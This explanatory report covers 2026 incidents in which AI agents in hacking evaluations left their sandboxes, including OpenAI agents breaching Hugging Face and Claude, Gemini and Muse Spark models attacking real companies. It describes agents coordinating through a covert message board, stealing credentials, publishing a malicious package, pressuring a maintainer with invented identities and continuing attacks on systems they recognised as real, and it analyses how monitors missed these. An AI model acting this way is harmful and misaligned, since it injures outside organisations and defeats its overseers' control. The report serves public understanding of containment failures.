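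This argument has limits. Some of the scrutiny came from information OpenAI hadn't volunteered. Blumenthal's letter quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Publicity can also be useful to a lab. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

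If every lab had to report incidents, the honest ones would no longer stand out. Hoefer writes that after Anthropic reported the visa applications, a White House task force said all AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. Whether such a rule encourages openness depends partly on the penalties, because a lab that expects the same punishment whether or not it reports a failure still has a reason to hope nobody notices.

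## Who noticed the Hugging Face breach first, and when

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. By Monday 13 July 2026 it had found an intruder on its servers and shut it out, and it told the public on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that the intruder was a group of its own models. Some OpenAI staff had seen models getting onto the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and others had looked into two more alerts since then, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to make sense of these clues.

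### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

OpenAI gives no exact date for the first sighting. In its August technical report, it writes that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and that "around the same time", an internal team saw an agent going online when it shouldn't have and exchanging messages with other agents. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom the team told, or whether anyone considered stopping the agents.

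On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised letting the run continue. OpenAI's wording suggests that responders had already found agents leaving messages for one another on a server meant for distributing software packages, and using it to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Scanning is normal for a model taking a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like the test working as planned, but the shared company server wasn't part of the test.

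The agents had gained administrator control of that server the day before. OpenAI found out on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had overloaded the server and caused an outage the previous evening. Responders found an unauthorised user account and changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. On 6 July, they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

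OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI's wording suggests that the June responders had already identified the board. If so, the company's incident records from eight days earlier mentioned it.

All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on weekends. That may have affected who was available to assess them, though OpenAI doesn't mention this.

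### How Hugging Face caught the intruder

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and they ran their first command there that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers that run as one system). The last action in Hugging Face's records was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after its security team had cut network access, so the agents had been inside for about 58 hours. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives a longer figure of roughly four and a half days for the whole campaign, counting from 9 July, when the agents were still building a base on someone else's machine.

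Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security data. The system flagged the compromise by correlating several alarms, none of which revealed the intruder on its own.

Hugging Face was more critical of itself in the post-mortem it published on 27 July. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze, several security layers raised signals during the attack, but nobody gave them the higher priority they should have had, and they weren't connected while the agents were at work. The two accounts are compatible if the signals were connected late. By noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the agents' actions took place on Saturday and Sunday. On 16 July Hugging Face said it had improved its alerting so that a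 serious signal would reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

Hugging Face made a milder version of OpenAI's mistake. Both companies initially failed to take alerts seriously enough, but Hugging Face acted on its alerts within three days. It also had to work from the traces an intruder left behind, whereas OpenAI had records of what its own models had done.

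### The damage

The breach did little damage to customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

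OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging platform. According to SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a security training course, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because engineers couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real malware.

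According to the same page, Hugging Face's position is that no user data was taken. That understates what happened, since OpenAI describes agents downloading a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account and copying some private data into public datasets. The companies' accounts also differ slightly on tampering. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code repositories. OpenAI writes that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change to it, but that the proposal was closed and its branch deleted before anything reached production. Hugging Face may mean that no unauthorised change remained.

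The agents had enough access to do far more harm than they did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the post-mortem, said they sent destructive commands to the cloud systems only as simulations. Forlini (2026) quotes him in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* and adds that most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed.

### How stolen credentials joined the two investigations

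When Hugging Face went public on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system had attacked it but not whose. It was telling users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. (A timeline that Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, built from an OpenAI talk places this contact under 16 July.)

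Hugging Face's disclosure described a swarm of agents, apparently built on a security-research tool and working from many short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI had been running thousands of hacking tests in sandboxes, and less than two weeks earlier it had found one of its own servers under an unauthorised administrator's control. OpenAI does not report having suspected a connection on 17 July.

OpenAI didn't start investigating until 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own research network. The company says these attacks played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud stores, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data.

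On 20 July, responders searched files that the agents had saved in an outside storage account and found credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them because an intruder had stolen them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

One shared credential could have been a coincidence, since many of the credentials the agents used had already leaked onto the internet. Two shared credentials, the same storage account and an OpenAI server name were together much less likely to be a coincidence. Hugging Face may have had the server name, the most direct clue, for some time. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found it or whether Hugging Face recognised it as OpenAI's. If the name was already in Hugging Face's files on 17 July, the companies were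 in touch for three days without putting the evidence together.

The table shows when each of OpenAI's signals occurred relative to the start of the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July and OpenAI's recognition of its role on 20 July.

| Signal | What OpenAI did | Days before the break-in | Days before recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees disallowed internet access | Not disclosed | 46 | 55 |
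| 27 June: an alert leads to an ExploitGym run | Let the run continue | 14 | 23 |
| 5 July: responders find an administrator-level compromise | Rebuilt the server, resumed tests on 7 July | 6 | 15 |
| 16 July: Hugging Face publishes | Made contact as a customer on 17 July | – | 4 |
| 19 July: a new alert | Stopped the tests | – | 1 |

OpenAI took nine days to detect the breach, from 11 to 20 July. The 55-day figure is how long OpenAI had evidence of escaping agents before it understood where they had gone, counting from May, before the breach happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, less than a day after detecting the breach, and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already known about the intrusion for a week, but it learned from OpenAI who was responsible.

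### How the accounts changed

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally." In the next sentence, it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. Both claims are true, but readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its models attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's alert was about a different attack and came six days after the one on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI traced the alert to the Hugging Face attack only with Hugging Face's help.

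OpenAI's statement mentioned none of the earlier signals. The company called its findings preliminary and had known of its role for only a day, so it may not yet have connected the late-May sighting to the breach. It had less excuse for omitting the 5 July compromise, which was serious enough that OpenAI took a server offline.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI named the software with the flaw, JFrog's Artifactory, and disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. It had first described the unnamed model as "pre-release", but now said it was a research prototype never meant for the public. It also wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That wording did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already come out that month. In August OpenAI reported that agents running on Sol had executed code on a Hugging Face server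 and copied private data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face's post-mortem was much more detailed. It listed the attack's steps to the minute, quoted commands, and named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the forensic work. Hugging Face corrected it on 29 July to clarify that Modal, a cloud company, had not been hacked. The agents had used an application that one of Modal's customers had left open. Forlini observed that day that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew exactly when the company had realised its models were responsible.

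OpenAI gave a fuller chronology at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, starting with the agents' first attempts in May. The company told the story of the already-revoked credentials in the same talk. But Willison's timeline of the talk has no entry for the team that saw disallowed internet access in late May or for the alert of 27 June. A reader of the timeline would think the agents had gone unnoticed until they crashed the server in July.

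OpenAI filled in both on 26 August, in the technical report and a shorter post. Most coverage focused on them. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) led with the late-May sighting. The summary of *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. That merges two events. OpenAI describes only one decision to let an evaluation run, which it made in June, and what happened after the May sighting is still unknown.

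The August post also gave a different motive for the agents' attack. Hugging Face had inferred that they broke in to steal the test's answers. OpenAI now wrote that most of the agents already had them and kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had got the answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI still hasn't published the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that ExploitGym comes with standard templates that a company can use as they are or rewrite, and that OpenAI didn't answer a question about which it had done. The prompt matters because, judging by OpenAI's own figures, a different prompt and software setup can cut the rate of break-ins a hundredfold. In July the company said only that the test prompts models to pursue advanced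 exploitation "using complex attack paths". In August it quoted one agent's reasoning, which included the line "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." So the instructions apparently gave the agents a target. It is unknown whether they also told the agents to leave everything else alone. If they didn't, part of the blame shifts from the model to whoever wrote the instructions.

The timeline moved back again in September, when Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to map the network, although they saw no evidence that the agents had got in. OpenAI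 replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but its disclosure described only an agent using one leaked credential to look for a file.

If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, OpenAI's agents were testing Hugging Face's defences 59 days before they broke through. There is no sign that either company noticed at the time. OpenAI said it had since privately notified Hugging Face about the activity he flagged.

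### What the outside reviewers could check

METR has published the terms of its review with Redwood Research. The three reviewers took no payment and spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The review covered 26 June to 13 July but concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave the reviewers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them use its models at unusually high volumes to read the transcripts.

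OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. In return, the reviewers could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They stated that it had not, except where noted in the report. OpenAI also gave feedback unrelated to confidentiality, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

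These terms are good for studying what the agents did but much less useful for establishing what OpenAI's staff knew. The late-May sighting and the alert of 19 July fall outside the review's dates, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation. The alert of 27 June and the compromise of 5 July are within the dates, but the reviewers were studying the models' behaviour. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its key findings, but OpenAI describes it as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers.

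Outsiders therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's own account for the dates and decisions inside the company. The unflattering parts are fairly credible, because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a June alert that its staff let pass. It is harder to judge what the account leaves out.

### What an earlier stop would have required

OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations once before the breach, after finding the compromised server on 5 July. It resumed them on 7 July, once engineers had repaired the flaw they had found, but the agents found other flaws within days. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have helped either if OpenAI had restarted it a few days later with a patched server.

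Halting the tests would have been effective only if they stayed halted until someone understood why agents kept attacking the same server. That person needed to know about the internet access in May, the message board in June and the administrator account in July. Each looks manageable alone. A network scan is unsurprising during a hacking test, and a crashed server with a known flaw needs repair. Together, the events showed that agents were cooperating and had repeatedly got out of their sandboxes. Existing monitoring was enough to reveal this, if whoever saw a model cross a boundary had been required to tell the people who could halt the tests. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on escalation and on who can stop a run.

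Closing the server to messages in late May might have gained OpenAI time and also produced a somewhat different model. By Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, about 16 days after the first sighting, and this appears to be the model that later led the attack. OpenAI says the model trained while the message board and the internet connection were open, and found that training sometimes rewarded models for such workarounds, which made them more common. Closing the server might not have been enough, since OpenAI found rare cases of agents improvising other channels in the training of several models.

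A longer stop would also have caused a delay, which OpenAI's executives may not have been willing to accept. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report of 29 September about two employees who had emailed top executives months earlier. They were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time, and the employees said no extra protection followed.

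The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages. Their warning was about monitoring in general, so it doesn't show that executives knew of any particular escape. The warning is still the most direct evidence in this case for the critics' claim that the rush to release models weakens safeguards. If the report is right, better communication between teams might not have been enough, because executives had already decided that testing shouldn't slow down.

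Hugging Face had much less time. To stop the agents before they controlled several clusters, a responder would have had to connect the alerts within about half a day, starting on a Saturday afternoon.

OpenAI described the early signals differently in two documents it published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it accepted fault, writing that they "should have" and listing weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings among the causes of the incident. Constantin's headline goes further than either document by attributing to OpenAI the claim that the signals could have prevented the breach. OpenAI claimed only that it could have responded earlier, and its failed repair in July shows that an earlier response would not necessarily have been enough.

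## Break-ins by AI models that were found by searching old test records

Two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. It found that Claude models had broken into three organisations since April without anyone at Anthropic noticing. Within two months OpenAI, Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins, all in tests run by the same contractor.

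### Anthropic's two searches

On Thursday 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It notified its contractor, Irregular, and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. Anthropic writes that the two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the activity. The earliest break-ins went undetected for 12 to 16 weeks, and notification took another three or four days, including a weekend.

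The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, but the search was incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had relied on AI agents for the search, and that they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, and the oldest incident went undetected for at least six months.

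Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass for traces of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, though there may have been milder ones. Finding the known incidents again is fair evidence that the search catches break-ins of that type, but weaker evidence that it catches types nobody has thought to look for.

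METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, compared with the six days METR's team spent at OpenAI, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information.

### What the models did

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but didn't specify where it could look.

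In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious damage it had found. According to the later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletion was not in the July post.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach the company's live database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic has released fewer details about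 the January case. It says the model broke into third parties after failing to abort its task, and provisionally rates the incident as no worse than the others.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It has since backed away from that view. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly said that the evidence came from real systems about 1% of the time. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards carrying on, and its behaviour as reckless.

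The July post also described it as somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped unprompted. That may have been luck, because when researchers re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the replays. A simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario provides better evidence that newer models have improved. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%, which is still a high rate for a model that might be connected to the internet by mistake.

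### Checks that would have caught the break-ins

Anthropic blames the open internet connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the connection was open. CyberScoop quotes Irregular's statement that internet access was "unintentionally made available". But a source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). If the source is right, the problem was an incomplete agreement between the companies rather than a wrong setting. Either way, someone could have found the open connection before the test by trying to load a web page from inside the sandbox.

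Each test run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the internet at its 30th action and didn't publish the package until around its 1,400th, so an alarm on the first unexpected connection would have given a human hours to step in.

Anthropic had no such alarm on these tests. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", meaning the setup of the test environment. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to catch something this rare. If Anthropic had reviewed a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six bad ones (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53).

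Anthropic has now tested its safeguards against the records of the three main incidents, a test missing from its July account. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three, though they might also have blocked the exercise. The classifiers that screen risky actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

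One new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because its assessment relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. A monitor that depends on the model's own account can repeat the model's mistakes. An alarm on the network connection is a more independent layer because it doesn't use that account.

Clearer instructions may also help less than Anthropic first hoped. The July post suggested that Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. When researchers added a reminder of the scope to the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. These reminders came well into the attack, so an instruction at the start might work better.

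### One contractor, four labs

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. It raised $80 million in September 2025, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Labs hire it to build hacking exercises and help run them on unreleased models.

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI about a break-in by OpenAI's models that resembled the Opus 4.7 case. OpenAI wrote on 4 August that a model had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then used credentials it found there to operate the site. The Hugging Face breach was separate, although eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) counts it among Irregular's cases.

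By early August reporters were asking whether other clients of Irregular were affected. In The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, an Irregular spokesperson called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether there were others. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer. Irregular said in September that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July, so it already knew about Google when it declined to answer.

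Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published later in August, said that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that the company had fixed it before Anthropic's announcement. It also said Irregular had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" before publishing, though Google's public confirmation came weeks later. The "single scenario" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of the three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario, unless Irregular meant a template that they all shared. The post gave no dates for the corrective measures and named nobody responsible for them. One critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

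A single fault at Irregular, the shared contractor, probably explains all four labs' incidents, so they don't count as four independent signs that sandboxes leak. They are also evidence of how the labs check their suppliers. If each lab had independently inspected Irregular's environment with an even chance of spotting the open connection, all four would have missed it only one time in 16. It's more likely that the labs did little checking of this kind, or that they all checked in the same way and missed the same thing.

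It also weakens the labs' claim to have independent layers of protection. An outside tester is supposed to provide a second check. Here the tester also supplied the sandbox, which was the main barrier left once the other safeguards were off, so a single error could remove it. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, was surprised the labs had needed so long to spot the behaviour and thought they should have been watching in real time.

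### Meta and Google

Meta's case became public through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported for The Information that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's own disclosure to 5 August. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson, who attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

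Google took much longer to disclose its break-ins. Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, again because the fictional companies in the tests had the names of real ones. According to RMF24's Polish report on Google's statement, *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, Google learned of this in July, after Irregular reviewed its past work in response to the Hugging Face breach. Google then investigated and informed the sites' owners and the federal authorities. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, recounts that Google didn't tell the public until 18 September, when it confirmed a story the Wall Street Journal had broken. That was about seven weeks after Irregular notified the labs.

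Google's reason for not disclosing the break-ins publicly was that its safety measures had worked. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports Google's argument that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the model reportedly took no information. Both points distinguish these break-ins from the worst of Anthropic's cases, and Google did tell the victims.

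The argument is still flawed, because the safeguard that worked was the model's own restraint, and it worked only after the model had broken in. Anthropic's research model also stopped on its own in the original incident, but it continued attacking in most of the replays. Gemini stopped all three times, which is better evidence than a single stop, but Google can't know how reliable that restraint is without similar replays. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly.

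### A test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident that July. Agents running on a research system began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the system, and within about an hour staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

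AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test, taking 19 actions across those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

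No sandbox failed, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It also made mistakes in some of the prompts, which led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. These mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behavior, since some broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

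Both Sol actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of Sol's 35. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500, mainly because every AISI run had a working connection and most of Anthropic's probably didn't. The AISI figures are therefore a better indication of how often a model with a route to real systems will attack them, which is the question that matters for containment. But they come from one exercise with some faulty prompts and shouldn't be generalized to other kinds of work.

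AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system built to watch the test, so agents with more ordinary-looking traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer. Still, AISI took three days to detect its incident, while the labs and Irregular took months to detect theirs. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published the next day. According to OpenAI's account, Sol had found and used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The two models had never been set up to work together.

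### Tens of thousands of episodes

According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Reuters reported at the end of July that OpenAI was investigating more cases in which its agents had escaped containment. Calcalist reported that one source described these cases as limited and believed none of the agents had left OpenAI's own network. On 26 September, Mills' *Scoop* (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

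The figure comes from unnamed sources and covers far more than break-ins. It counts episodes in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", such as getting around guardrails, trying to bypass monitors, setting up message boards, escaping sandboxes and hijacking websites. It includes failed attempts. The episodes happened both in internal tests and in the real world, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

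Nobody has said how many of the episodes were deliberate stress tests, in which a lab tries to provoke bad behaviour to see whether its safeguards hold. Mills's sources say only that "some" of the testing was of this kind. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) describes the behaviour as something the companies facilitate for internal safety testing, which makes the total sound more benign than the Axios report does. But it would be badly misleading to treat every episode as equal to the Hugging Face breach, which Sam Altman said was the worst OpenAI had seen. The intrusion into an Australian government website was probably also more severe than most.

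Labs run so many tests that we should expect a large number of episodes of misbehavior. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, and Mills's sources say that labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If two labs each ran 700,000 tests and a model misbehaved in 1.5% of them, there would be 21,000 episodes (1,400,000 × 0.015).

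But the 1.5% comes from experiments in which the task couldn't be solved without escaping, so it's wrong to apply it to every run. Suppose instead that only a tenth of the runs were like that, and that models misbehaved in 0.05% of the rest:

| Type of run | Runs | Rate | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | 140,000 | 1.5% | 2,100 |
| Ordinary tests | 1,260,000 | 0.05% | 630 |
| Total | 1,400,000 | | 2,730 |

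The total falls by almost 90%. The 630 episodes in ordinary tests would be more worrying because nobody tried to provoke them, but they make up less than a quarter of the total. A count that combines them with episodes that testers tried to provoke can rise either because models are getting worse or because a lab is testing them harder.

The true number of runs may also be much larger than in this example. Anthropic's second search covered 481 million transcripts, though one run can produce several. At a rate of one episode per 10,000 transcripts, that would be about 48,000 episodes. The company found four break-ins among them as serious as those it had already reported. The same lab could therefore accurately report either tens of thousands of incidents or four serious break-ins.

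### Does a search prompted by a rival count as self-discovery?

Anthropic lists its "proactive review" first among the differences between its case and OpenAI's. It acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, and Willison (2026) gives more of the credit to OpenAI. Whether Anthropic's case counts as self-discovery depends on whether the term refers to who found the evidence, what prompted the search, or who told the public.

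| Case | Who found it | What led to it | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic | OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic, January incident | Anthropic | Gathering records for METR | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Irregular | Irregular's investigation | OpenAI, 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | Irregular's investigation | The Information, August |
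| Google | Irregular | Irregular's review after the Hugging Face breach | Wall Street Journal, September |
| AISI's test | AISI | Its own security alert | AISI, 4 August |

Anthropic deserves most of the credit for honesty that it claims for its review. Meta and Google learned about the same fault at about the same time, but in both cases a newspaper or news site reported it before the company did. The critics' account of forced disclosure fits those two companies much better than it fits Anthropic.

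The review is very weak evidence of good monitoring. Anthropic had held the records of the January incident for months, and none of its routine processes had flagged them. Even the July search can be traced to Hugging Face's alarm, as can much of what the public now knows about break-ins by AI models.

Missing the January case probably had consequences. It came from the same contractor's tests and also involved an internet connection that was supposed to be closed. If Anthropic had spotted it then and told Irregular, they might have closed the path before the break-ins of April and May, including Google's. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring and promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour. If this monitoring caught a break-in within days, without a rival's announcement to prompt it, that would be a much better example of self-discovery than the one in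 July.

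## Leaks from AI labs and intrusions into them

Since 2023, outsiders have got into systems belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic or their suppliers at least five times, and Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek have left internal files exposed on the internet. An OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial over a recording device hidden in a meeting room. In most of these cases, a journalist, a security company or a prosecutor informed the public before the lab did.

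### The early cases

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from staff discussions about the company's technology. Executives told employees and the board that April. The public learned of it in July 2024 from The New York Times, which reported that the intruder hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

According to TechStory, the newspaper's sources gave two reasons for the silence. The intruder had taken no customer or partner information, and executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The executives therefore saw no threat to national security and didn't inform law enforcement. The second reason is weak, because a private thief can sell what he takes, and OpenAI gave up the help of the people best placed to check who the intruder was.

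Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the memo was a large part of the reason, which OpenAI denied.

In January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming famous, the cloud security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company, and Wiz published the finding. Wiz thought others had probably seen the database too, because it was so easy to find.

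In November 2025 a thief took data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website. The data included names, email addresses, rough locations and account numbers, according to ETN, but no conversations, passwords, keys or payment details. Mixpanel noticed the attack on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI then announced the theft, dropped Mixpanel, and promised to contact everyone affected and demand better security from its other suppliers. OpenAI disclosed this fairly minor theft promptly, which was easy to do because the fault lay with another company.

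### Two leaks of Claude Mythos

In March 2026 Fortune found draft material about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic hadn't yet announced, in files the company had left exposed. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software.

The second leak gave outsiders use of the model itself. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. On 21 April, two weeks after the model was announced, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people from a Discord group had been using it regularly. According to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

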